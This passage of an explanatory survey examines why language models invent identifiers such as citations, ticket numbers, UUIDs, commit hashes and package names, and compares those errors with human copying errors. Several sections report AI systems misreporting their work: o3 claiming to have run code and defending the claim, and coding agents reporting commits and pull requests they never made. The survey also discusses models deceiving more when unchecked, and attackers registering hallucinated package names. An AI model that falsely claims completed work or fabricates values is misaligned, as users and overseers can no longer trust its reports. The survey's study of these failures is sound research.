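Chen and colleagues say that turning the neurons off improves performance across fields. Compared with the unchanged model, turning them off clearly improved only titles and authors, by about six points each. DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. The broader claim depends on a comparison with turning off random neurons, where the selected neurons did better on four fields and tied on venues. The p-value for that comparison was 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only four usable pairs it couldn't have been lower. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so an improvement of six points is about six references.

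Amplifying the neurons had much larger effects, but these are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced the accuracy of titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced the accuracy of author names to zero and of DOIs to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles.

The DOI neurons give better evidence of a specific effect. Amplifying them reduced the accuracy of DOIs by 16.5 points, while the accuracy of every other part of the reference rose by 4 to 11 points. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it suggests that the way a model produces an identifier can fail separately from the way it produces the rest of the reference.

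### Asking the model the same question several times

Probes need access to a model's activations. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, instead tried to detect invented references using only questions to the model. They asked six models, including GPT-4, for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and used a search engine to check which titles existed. They found that 46.8% of GPT-4's titles did not exist, compared with 76.7% for the worst model, a mid-sized Llama 2.

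The researchers then questioned each model in two ways about the titles it had generated. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the title existed and counted how often the model answered yes. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it, then had the model assess how well the three lists of authors agreed. As in the recurrence check for references, the answers should agree if the model has learned about a real paper and vary if it has made one up.

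The method resembles the way detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. In one example, a model answers yes when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but it names Ran Gelles and two colleagues as the authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

For GPT-4, the indirect method distinguished real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, about the same as the simplest direct question (0.887). The indirect method worked better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Combining the two worked best for every model, but neither method worked well on the smallest Llama 2.

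The indirect method fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite failure occurs when a paper is real but the model never learned who wrote it. This could be common, since author names are the weakest part of most references.

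Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references. They suggest that developers may be able to reduce fabrication by changing how models generate text, without changing how they are trained.

### What it means for a model to know

Saying that a model "knows" something can mean that its activations contain the information, that it uses the information to answer, or that it can report it. A probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the model's answers. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They have to question the model to find out whether it can report the information.

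There is fairly good evidence that models use a signal of familiarity. In both Haiku and Gemma, changing the relevant features made the models decline or answer. There is much less evidence that models use the signals Chen and colleagues found, since turning off the associated neurons improved only two parts of the reference.

Chen and colleagues' probes read the activations for an entry after the model had written it. If the signal appears only then, it comes too late to prevent the fabrication, though the model could still go back and correct it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal before the answer, at the end of the question, and found a feature in an older Gemma model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. That is better than guessing, but given one right and one wrong answer, the feature would rank them in the wrong order more than a quarter of the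 time.

Consistency checks have a related problem. When GPT-4 names different authors for the same title in three sessions, only someone who compares the sessions can see the disagreement. The direct questions are better evidence that GPT-4 could report the difference between real and invented titles, but it answered them in a new session, with the finished title in the prompt. Recognising that a title is unfamiliar may be easier than predicting that the next title will be invented.

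Smaller models may not be able to report a sense of familiarity at all. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew various names, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Raising the features for known and unknown names shifted these answers only slightly, although the same features strongly affected whether the model declined a question.

A simpler sign that a model doesn't know a private ticket number is an even spread of probabilities over the digits, which software could detect without a probe. But by then the model has already started to give a number, so a mechanism that prevents the guess has to use information available before the first token of the answer.

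### Ignorance, indifference or deception

People who agree on all of these results can still disagree about how to describe a fabrication. One reading is that the model makes an error without being aware of it. It gives PAY-3092 because its training made a number the likely continuation, and nothing in the model marks the number as false. The Karpathy case fits this reading well, because Haiku's features wrongly indicated that it could answer.

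Another reading, which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), is that models are indifferent to the truth. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and failing. In their view, ChatGPT aims to produce text that sounds like a person wrote it, and does so in the same way whether the text turns out true or false.

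Anthropic uses Frankfurt's term for a similar case. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. (They can't rule out a calculation that their method missed.)

Indifference to the truth is a good description of how a model chooses the digits of PAY-3092, but a less accurate one of its decision to give a number at all. If a model has features that separate known names from unknown ones, and those features change whether it answers, then its output depends on something related to the truth. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that familiarity isn't truth, and the Karpathy error shows that a model can recognize a name and still give a false answer about it.

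The remaining interpretation is deception. Anthropic's work on lie detection treats a model as dishonest when it makes statements it believes to be false. Calling a model dishonest in this sense is a much stronger claim than saying that its statement is false, or even that it had no basis for the statement.

The best-known case for this reading comes from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the non-profit research lab Transluce. The lab reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions that it couldn't have taken, such as running Python code when it had no access to Python. It also defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

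This looks more like lying than an invented citation does, because the false claim is about what the model has just done, but there are other possible explanations. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model uses tools such as Python and web browsing while it reasons, so it may have learned to describe running code and kept doing so when it had no such tool. Transluce also points out that o3 doesn't see its earlier reasoning in later turns of a conversation. If a user then asks how it got a number, it can't check that reasoning and can only produce a plausible explanation.

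AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models working as agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The models had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest says that most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations "or possibly lies". A false claim in an email might help persuade its reader, but an invented address keeps the email from reaching anyone, so the addresses are much easier to explain as guesses than as deception.

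### Evidence that would separate the readings

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, make the general point that a confused model and a scheming one can behave in the same way but need different fixes, so researchers need evidence about the cause. For invented identifiers, each reading makes different predictions:

| Test | Error without awareness | Indifference | Deception |
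|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a signal, before the answer, that the fact is missing | None, or a wrong one | May exist, but changing it has no effect | Exists and affects what the model writes |
| Tell the model that the user will check the number | No change | No change | Fewer fabrications |
| Ask in a separate session whether the number is real | Often says yes | May say no | May say no if it has nothing to gain |

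Existing work covers parts of the first and last rows, with mixed results. Haiku's signal about Karpathy was wrong, as we would expect from an error without awareness. But GPT-4 could often identify its invented titles when asked separately, so it had some of the relevant information. This is compatible with indifference, deception, or an error that the model could have caught by checking.

The middle row would be the most informative, and it would be easy to test with a ticket number. Researchers could tell a model in half the trials that the user has the tracker open, and in the other half that nobody can look the number up. If the model fabricated mainly when nobody could check, that would be evidence of deception, though not conclusive evidence. People also write more carefully when a reader can check their work, and a model could have learned that pattern from its training text without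 any aim to deceive. The researchers would also need to show that the model's activations marked the number as unfounded before the model wrote it, and that this signal led it to give a number instead of declining.

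## Ticket numbers, commit hashes and package names in tool use

Most of the tests described so far asked a model to recall a reference from its weights. Many models now work as agents, which means that they can use tools, such as a search of the payments tracker or a command that saves a change in Git. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the values it needs in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model has in front of it. The true identifier may already be in the context, the model may be able to get it with a tool, or it may be unavailable. The three explanations of fabrication make different predictions in each situation:

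| Where the true identifier is | Identifiers have no pattern | Training rewards an answer | Familiarity misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context | Little invention, because the model can copy | Little invention, because the right answer is easy to give | Little invention, because the model does have the answer |
| Obtainable with a tool | Invention whenever the model skips the lookup | A lookup, if someone checks the identifier | A skipped lookup when the subject is familiar |
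| Unavailable | Any value is almost certainly wrong | A value, if asking earns nothing | A value when the rest of the request is familiar |

All three explanations predict that models should almost never invent an identifier that is already in the context. The errors that remain are mostly copying errors, which have a different cause.

### How a model copies a string

Suppose the context contains the line "Refund fails: PAY-4817" and the model has to repeat the ticket number. After writing "PAY-4", it can find where those characters appeared earlier and predict the next character, 8. It then does the same with "PAY-48", and so on to the end. Induction heads are the parts of the network that do this.

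The method works well if the last few characters occur only once in the context. In a random string they usually do, so randomness makes copying easier. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy strings of random letters almost flawlessly, but often continued too long or stopped early when a string contained long runs of one letter. This contradicts a common explanation of copying errors, given for example in tianpan.co's *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy*, that models are bad at reproducing random strings because they learned to predict patterns.

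Models have trouble copying repetitive text because the characters they have just written match several places in it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro two kinds of input to copy: strings made of only two symbols, and lists of 200 to 500 measurements that rose and fell in regular waves. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. In another test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 tokens and then changed some tokens at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left intact.

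A model could avoid the problem by keeping track of its position and fetching the 500th token when it needs the 500th. Wen and colleagues argue that models use a mixture of position and matching. In a small model they trained to copy, the last layer attended to the correct token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. Their test strings were far longer and more repetitive than any ticket number, so the accuracy figures don't apply to identifiers.

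The mechanism probably does carry over when a context contains several similar identifiers. Suppose the tracker search returned PAY-4817 for failed refunds and PAY-4831 for duplicate refunds. After "PAY-48", matching finds two possible next digits, 1 and 3, and the model has to use the descriptions to choose between them. If it wrongly writes 3, "PAY-483" occurs only once, so the same matching process will correctly copy the rest of the wrong number. When identifiers are this similar, the model should therefore write another ticket's number more often than a slightly altered number that isn't in the context.

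Many systems label their records with UUIDs, strings of 32 hexadecimal characters that are long enough for software to generate them without checking for duplicates. Some UUIDs are nearly identical to others, even though they look random. The example in Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) is of a type that starts with the time of creation, so two UUIDs of this type made within the same minute will often share their first eight characters.

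Longer identifiers are also more prone to error, because a model can get any of their tokens wrong. Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, counted 24 tokens in one UUID, while Dexter estimates about 10 (the number depends on how a model divides up text). A model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time will get a 24-token UUID wrong 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a one-token identifier.

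### Measured errors with UUIDs

Hale, who works on a programming tool for language models, gave Claude Haiku a list of 200 items that belonged to 100 classes. The model had to write out each class's identifier once, with the names and number of its items. Hale ran the test twice with UUIDs and twice with whole numbers as the identifiers:

| Identifiers in the prompt | Errors, run 1 | Errors, run 2 |
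|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Whole numbers | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs that software replaced with whole numbers | 5 | 6 |

The totals combine misspelled identifiers, missing identifiers and wrong counts of items, so they are not rates of copying errors. One misspelled UUID may count twice, since the correct one is then missing. Hale describes the UUID errors as typos, truncations and omissions. The typos and truncations are near misses by the definitions used here, but Hale doesn't say how many of each there were.

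With half as many items and classes, all three methods produced only two to four errors. If each token carried a fixed risk of error, doubling the list would have doubled the errors, but with UUIDs they rose at least sevenfold. This suggests that the main difficulty is keeping many identifiers apart, or keeping one's place among them, rather than the length of each one. Two runs are weak evidence for that, particularly as the second produced more than twice as many errors as the first. A larger model, Claude Opus 4, was 100% accurate with whole numbers and 80% accurate with UUIDs, though both models are now old.

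Other reports describe the errors without counting them. Dexter found that models occasionally swapped two characters or mixed up two UUIDs. Verma, in *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, describes invented identifiers and says that smaller models produce more of them. But a developer usually sees only a UUID that matches no record. As with DOIs and hashes, that alone doesn't show whether the model miscopied it or made it up.

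A wrong account number can instead belong to a real customer. In a scenario from tianpan.co, an agent refunds acct_7H9j2 when the customer's account is acct_7H9j3, and the money goes to a stranger. If the stranger's account number was in the context, the model confused the two accounts. If it wasn't, the model invented a number close to the right one that happened to match a real account. The scenario is an illustration, and the article has no data on how often this happens.

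Lenient software can also match a bad identifier to a real record. Tarkhanov (2025) describes how a model might build an invoice reference from the wrong identifier, a UUID beginning "22ecb3fd". The web framework Rails takes the first run of digits, so it would look up invoice 22. The record would not show that the model had used the wrong string.

Copying an identifier accurately does not help if the identifier in the context is false. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a machine-written test task in which the instructions tell an agent to use account U55201, which does not exist in the database. An agent that copies the number faithfully will fail, and its record will show a lookup for an invented account.

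### When the model could look the identifier up

A model that can search the tracker doesn't need to guess a ticket number, but it can still make the mistake of using a value before obtaining it. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) sorted the errors that models made in tasks requiring several tool calls in sequence. Between 66.8% and 81.3% of failures came from using a value that no earlier call or input had established, a category that includes calls made in the wrong order as well as invented values. Most of the other failures came from misusing a value the model already had.

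Some guesses are reasonable. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, counts a value as fabricated only if a grader can't trace it to the user, an earlier tool result or another legitimate source. If a lookup fails, the agent may try a variation on what the caller said, such as "d" in place of "b", because the caller's words are still the source. This is sensible when few other bookings have similar codes. In a tracker where 40% of possible numbers belong to tickets, trying variations would soon find a ticket, but probably the wrong one.

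The clearest individual cases of invention involve commit hashes. Git returns the hash when it saves a change, so an agent that has made a commit can copy the hash from the result. Explyt, a company that sells a coding agent, collected public complaints about agents that reported work they hadn't done. In one, from April 2026, OpenAI's Codex reported that it had committed a change and opened a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into a project). The user downloaded the project's history and found none of the hashes Codex had given. Codex had also named a tool for opening pull requests that was not among its documented tools. In another complaint, Claude Code printed the commands for committing and merging its work but never ran them.

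According to Explyt, the model writes a tool call as ordinary text, no software runs it, and the model then treats its own prediction as the result. Reports of finished work often include a hash, so a model that has written "committed as" will continue with one. The commitment account explains this case better than it explains a first false citation, because the model has already falsely stated that a commit happened before it writes the false hash.

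If the incentive view is right, training could make agents careful with identifiers that a task depends on but leave them careless with those they only report, because a checker that tests whether the code works will penalise an agent that never saved its changes but may not check the summary. Nobody appears to have tested this.

These cases show that agents sometimes invent hashes, but not how often. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a rate. The researchers' software compared the descriptions and code of 23,247 pull requests by five agents and classed 1.7% as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. When the researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common problem (45.4%) was a claim about a change that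 the agent hadn't made. The study didn't count false hashes or ticket numbers, and in a validation sample the software missed almost half of the mismatches that people found.

### Package names

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can download by name from a public registry. Anyone can quickly check whether a name is in the registry, but most studies of package names have models write code from memory.

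In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

Most of these package names were fabrications rather than misspellings of real ones. The researchers measured the edit distance from each invented name to the nearest real one, which is the number of characters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one into the other. Only about 13% of the names were within two edits of a real package, and about half were six or more edits away. Six edits can replace most of the letters in a short name.

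Many invented package names recur when a model is given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten runs and 39% never appeared again. This fits the statistical view, because a package name usually describes what the package does, so its words are more predictable than the digits of a ticket number. Repeating the question can help expose an invented reference, but it is a poor way to test whether a package is real, because an invented package name may appear every time.

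Attackers can also register a package name that models often invent and wait for people to install it. According to Unblocked, a company that makes tools for programmers, the security firm Aikido registered the name react-codeshift in January 2026. The package had never existed, but 237 projects on GitHub already contained instructions for agents to install it. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Once someone registers an invented name, checking that the package exists no longer shows that a model invented it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) deals with this by also counting a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends.

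Newer studies have found the same problem but don't show whether it is getting better. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models didn't exist. This rate pools the names from all eight models, so a model that lists many packages has more influence on it. The eight include very small models, one of which produced 100,896 names, nearly half of them false. The rate would have been 32.3% if the study had also counted modules from Python's standard library, which are not in the package registry, as inventions.

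When the researchers retrieved relevant information and added it to the prompt, the rate of false names fell to 11.5%. This supports the prediction that supplying the information reduces invention.

Other languages have the problem too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the work to Rust, whose packages are called crates. Go identifies packages by web address, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses generated by the models it tested were false. For less common hosts, the models typically gave the address of a real Go package site, followed by a path that didn't exist. They got the familiar part of the identifier right but invented the specific part, as with a court citation that has a real volume and a false case name.

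### When the identifier is unavailable

A tool's specification lists its inputs and marks which are required. If a tool for closing tickets requires a ticket number, a model that starts to write the call has to put something in that field. Some systems enforce this by preventing the model from producing text that breaks the format. The model can still ask the user for the number, but only before it starts the call, much as it has to abstain before it writes "PAY-".

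*HammerBench* (2024) includes a case in which a user asks how many airline points he has, and the assistant asks for his name and ID number. He replies only that his name is Bob. The model then calls the tool with the name "Bob" and the ID "123456789". It invented this ID, which is about as predictable as a nine-digit number can be. With no information about the true digits, the model apparently used the ones that most often fill such a field in examples.

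Developers often test customer-service agents against a second model that plays the customer, and this model can also invent identifiers. In one conversation in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the simulated customer gave the order number #W4839216, which its instructions didn't support. The agent found no such order and asked the customer to check the number. The customer replied that it had no other number and ended the conversation. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing the simulated customer to say it doesn't remember the order number if the agent asks for one that isn't in its instructions. A simulated customer has no required field to fill in, but people in real conversations usually give a number when asked for one.

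*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports how often models act when something is missing in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. For part of the test, its designers took complete requests and removed either a value the user would have stated or a tool the model needed. In one such request, the user asks the model to buy shares without naming the company, and the model should ask which one.

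Each incomplete request has a complete twin, so Liu and Han could compare a model's behaviour on the two. They counted whether the model tried to change something, for example by placing an order or writing a file, and ignored calls that only looked up information. A model that always acts is right on every complete request and wrong on every incomplete one, so it averages 50%. So does a model that always asks. The results for 223 pairs were:

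| Model | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Average | Official score on the incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 52.0% |
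| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

The models acted on between 22% and 48% of the incomplete requests. The share with an invented identifier must be lower, because in 116 of the 223 pairs the missing item was a tool, not a value, and some requests included a step that didn't depend on what was missing. Where only a value was missing, GPT-5.4 tried to change something 11.4% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 21.7% of the time. Even these figures aren't limited to identifiers, because the missing values include things like amounts and file names.

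A language model that read the replies in which models held back judged that 86.5% of them asked for the missing value or reported that the tool was unavailable. For the share purchase, Qwen3.8-Max checked the user's login, balance and watchlist, then wrote that the company's symbol was missing and that it shouldn't guess for a trade it couldn't reverse.

The official scores rank the models differently because the leaderboard doesn't score the turn on which the model should ask for missing information. The simulated user supplies that information on the next turn, whatever the model did. If the model asks another question later, when the test expects a tool call, it fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 was best at deciding when to act but came sixth of seven on the official score.

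Liu and Han then added a line to GPT-5.4's instructions telling it to act and not to ask. The share of requests with a missing value on which it tried to change something doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%, while its official score on that part of the test rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. The opposite instruction made Gemma 4 31B act on fewer of these requests (12.0% instead of 21.7%), but its score on that part hardly changed, and its scores on the other three parts fell.

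This supports an indirect form of the incentive view. The researchers read ten of GPT-5.4's newly successful attempts line by line, and none had succeeded by guessing the missing value. Most of the gain came from later turns, where the model had previously stopped too soon. The leaderboard rewards a general habit of continuing, and a model with that habit also acts more often when it should ask. A developer who trained a model to score well on such a test could therefore make it invent more values without rewarding any invented value. The experiment changed the model's instructions, not its training, so it shows which behaviour scores well but not what any developer has done.

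None of these studies measures how often models invent ticket numbers. The closest evidence comes from a handful of cases with order numbers, passenger numbers and commit hashes, and from missing-value tests that cover many kinds of value.

### Lookups, aliases and the errors they leave

The most reliable way to prevent a model from corrupting an identifier is to have ordinary code insert it. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested this with references to 104 computer science papers, from clues such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in three ways. It used an ordinary web search, or it searched the bibliographic database DBLP and wrote out each entry itself, or it searched DBLP and passed the key of the chosen record to a program that copied the entry into a file. The results are averages over three runs:

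| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, code inserts the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search, the model invented page numbers and changed an unfamiliar author's name to a more common one, among other false details. These errors disappeared once the model had the database record in its context, even when it still wrote the entry itself, as all three explanations predict for identifiers in context. The model also left out DOIs, volumes and page numbers, and having code insert the entry corrected this.

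The share of wrong papers stayed at about 15% with either database method. Code can guarantee that the entry matches the key, but the model still has to choose the right key. Szeider attributes the wrong choices to clues that fitted several papers, and expects that a model could avoid many of these errors by asking the user which paper they meant.

Short aliases are a simpler remedy when a model handles many records. The software replaces each UUID with a label such as ITEM-1 before the model sees it, and restores the UUID afterwards. In Hale's test, this reduced the average number of errors from 48.5 to 5.5. Verma recommends aliases for long conversations because a label can stay the same from one turn to the next. The software can also reject any label the model produces that it never issued.

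But aliases also make a wrong identifier more likely to match a real record. If a model writes ITEM-71 instead of ITEM-17 in a list of 100, the lookup succeeds and returns the wrong record, whereas a miscopied UUID would have matched nothing. Aliases therefore make errors much rarer, but the remaining ones are harder to notice. If the model also had to give the record's title, the software could catch many of these errors by checking that the title and label belong together.

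Developers can also restrict the model to a list of permitted values so that it can't invent one. Verma suggests this for short, controlled tasks, and *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a similar idea to package names by monitoring them while the model writes. The model can still choose the wrong package from the list, and a list taken from a public registry will include any malicious packages that attackers have registered there.

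Restricting a model to a list ensures that its answer will be on the list. Verma's claim that such a model can't hallucinate is true only in that sense. If the search of the payments tracker missed the right ticket and the list has no "none of these" option, the model has to choose a wrong one. The developer would then get PAY-4818, a real ticket about something else, where an unrestricted model might have invented PAY-3092 or reported that it couldn't find the ticket.

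## How people get numbers and references wrong

Banks had to deal with false identifiers long before language models existed, because people wrote or typed account numbers incorrectly. Verhoeff (1969), a Dutch mathematician who designed ways to catch such errors, studied 22,733 of them from a clearing house, an institution that processes payments. Each case paired the right account number with the wrong one that someone had entered. In 12,112 of the pairs, both numbers had six digits, and the errors were of these types:

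| Error | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit wrong | 5 becomes 3 | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Two neighbouring digits swapped | 53 becomes 35 | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Two digits swapped across a third | 538 becomes 835 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Both digits of a double wrong | 44 becomes 77 | 67 | 0.6% |
| Sound-alike numbers | 30 becomes 13 | 59 | 0.5% |
| Two matching digits wrong, either side of a third | 434 becomes 737 | 35 | 0.3% |
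| Other errors in two digits | | 373 | 3.1% |
| Three or more digits wrong | | 668 | 5.5% |

The table leaves out pairs of different lengths, including the 2,343 cases (about 10% of all cases) in which the person dropped one digit. The figures also don't show how often people make errors, because Verhoeff had no count of the numbers people entered correctly.

Most of the errors in Verhoeff's sample were near misses, with 79% differing from the right number in a single digit and 3.1% in five or six. If people had made up six-digit numbers at random, only 54 in a million would have differed in a single digit, and about 89% would have been wrong in at least five of the six places.

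Even a wrong number that is very different from the correct one may be a real number copied by mistake. Verhoeff points out that someone may have entered a customer's telephone number instead of the account number, or copied the next entry in a directory. One pair of very different numbers appeared 89 times in the six-digit sample. People are unlikely to have invented the same wrong number that often, so it was probably in print or on file somewhere.

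The single-digit errors also followed patterns. A 5 became a 3 in 431 cases, but a 0 became a 7 in only four. Verhoeff suggests that people often confused 7 and 9 because the Dutch words, *zeven* and *negen*, sound alike. Similarly, 13 and 30 replaced each other 12 times, but 18 and 80 only once, because *achttien* and *tachtig* are easier to tell apart. More than half of the single-digit errors were in the last two places. Verhoeff thinks this is because people write from left to right, so they have to remember the last digits longest.

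### How a check digit works

Because human errors are so regular, an organisation can catch most of them by adding one extra digit to each number. The extra digit, called a check digit, depends on all the others. A method from IBM, which credit cards still use, works like this for the number 25386:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 6, 3 and 2 become 12, 6 and 4.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so the 12 becomes 3.
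3. Add these to the digits that stayed the same: 3 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 5 = 26.
4. Choose the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. Here it is 4, so the full number is 253864.

When someone enters the number, software repeats the sum and rejects any total that isn't a multiple of 10:

| Number entered | Error | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253864 | None | 30 | Accepted |
| 233864 | The 5 becomes a 3 | 28 | Rejected |
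| 235864 | The 5 and 3 swap places | 23 | Rejected |
| 283564 | The 5 and 8 swap places across the 3 | 30 | Accepted |

Without the doubling, the digits would add up to the same total in any order, and the method would miss every swap. With it, a digit usually adds a different amount when it moves one place, so the method catches every swap of neighbouring digits except 0 and 9. It also misses every swap across a third digit, because moving a digit two places doesn't change whether it is doubled.

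Verhoeff tested the IBM method on his set of 12,112 errors, and it missed 219 of them, or 1.8%. It would miss about 10% of randomly invented numbers, because a random number has a one in ten chance of ending in the right check digit. It would miss even more if whoever invented the numbers knew the rule.

No check digit can catch a mix-up in which someone correctly copies the wrong number, because, as Verhoeff notes, they will also copy its check digit correctly. He expected such errors to limit how much any better code could achieve.

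### Memory errors and slips

To copy a number, a person reads a few digits, remembers them for a moment and writes them down. Psychologists study the remembering step with serial recall tests, in which people see or hear a short list and repeat it in order. People often recall the right items in the wrong order, and a misplaced item is usually close to its correct position. This would explain why people swap neighbouring digits.

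People also replace items with similar ones. In *Acoustic Confusions in Immediate Memory* (1964), the British psychologist R. Conrad found that people who were shown letters tended to confuse those that sound alike, such as B and V, even though they hadn't heard them. People also sometimes recall an item from an earlier list by mistake, often in the position it had there. A clerk who enters account numbers all day could therefore put two digits of the last customer's number into the next one. The resulting number might not belong to any customer, even though all its digits came from real account numbers.

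Some errors arise in acting rather than remembering. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) describes a slip as an action the person didn't intend. Habit is a common cause, as when people write the previous year in January. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) contrasts slips with mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the intention was wrong. The colleague who swapped two digits of PAY-4817 made a slip, while the one who gave the next ticket's number made a mistake if they believed it was the right ticket.

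Someone who has made a slip will usually notice it when they compare the number with the original, but someone who has the wrong ticket in mind can check every digit and find nothing wrong. In both cases the person had a particular number in mind, so neither describes someone who supplies a number without having one in mind.

### Two kinds of error in references

Researchers who study references distinguish between citation errors and quotation errors. A citation error is a wrong detail in the reference, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a claim that the cited source doesn't support, whether or not the writer uses the source's exact words.

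Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% with a major error. In one major error, a writer claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. In a minor error, a writer referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

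The rate hasn't improved since such studies began in the 1980s. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher total of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%, but it calculated the rate differently. Most of the studies it covered divided the number of errors by the number of references, and writers often cite a reference more than once. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and makes 25 errors, the rate is 25% by the old method and 16% by the new one, which divides by the number of quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies by the new method, they got 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* also recalculated earlier results as a share of quotations and got 14.5%.

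Individual studies vary so much that these averages are only a rough guide. In the 2015 analysis, the total ranged from 6.7% to 83.0%. Some of the variation comes from judgement, since raters agree less about minor errors than about major ones.

These rates measure quotation errors, the human equivalent of a model citing a real paper that doesn't support the statement, so they are the wrong baseline for fabricated references. Jergas and Baethge's 2015 analysis excluded references so badly wrong that nobody could trace the source, so an invented paper would not have counted as an error.

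### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, used a citation database to check the volume, page and year in references to twelve well-known physics papers. Their counts add up to 914 references with an error out of 17,879, or 5.1%. The true rate is probably closer to 4%, because when they looked up 88 of the errors in the original articles, 16 of the references were correct there and the database had introduced the error.

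About two-thirds of the distinct misprints were types Verhoeff had found in account numbers: one wrong digit, one missing or extra digit, or two neighbouring digits swapped. Most of the others were combinations of these. In a few, only the page number was wrong, and it was completely different from the correct one. Simkin and Roychowdhury think the writer was copying from another paper's reference list and took the page number from a neighbouring entry.

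A 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Many of these misprints were identical. There were only 45 different ones, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury infer that most writers copy references from other papers. Their simplest calculation uses 196 misprinted citations, which contain 45 different misprints. The first person to make each misprint may have been looking at the original paper, but the other 151 people repeated an existing misprint, so they presumably copied it. At most 45 of the 196, or 23%, therefore took the details from the original.

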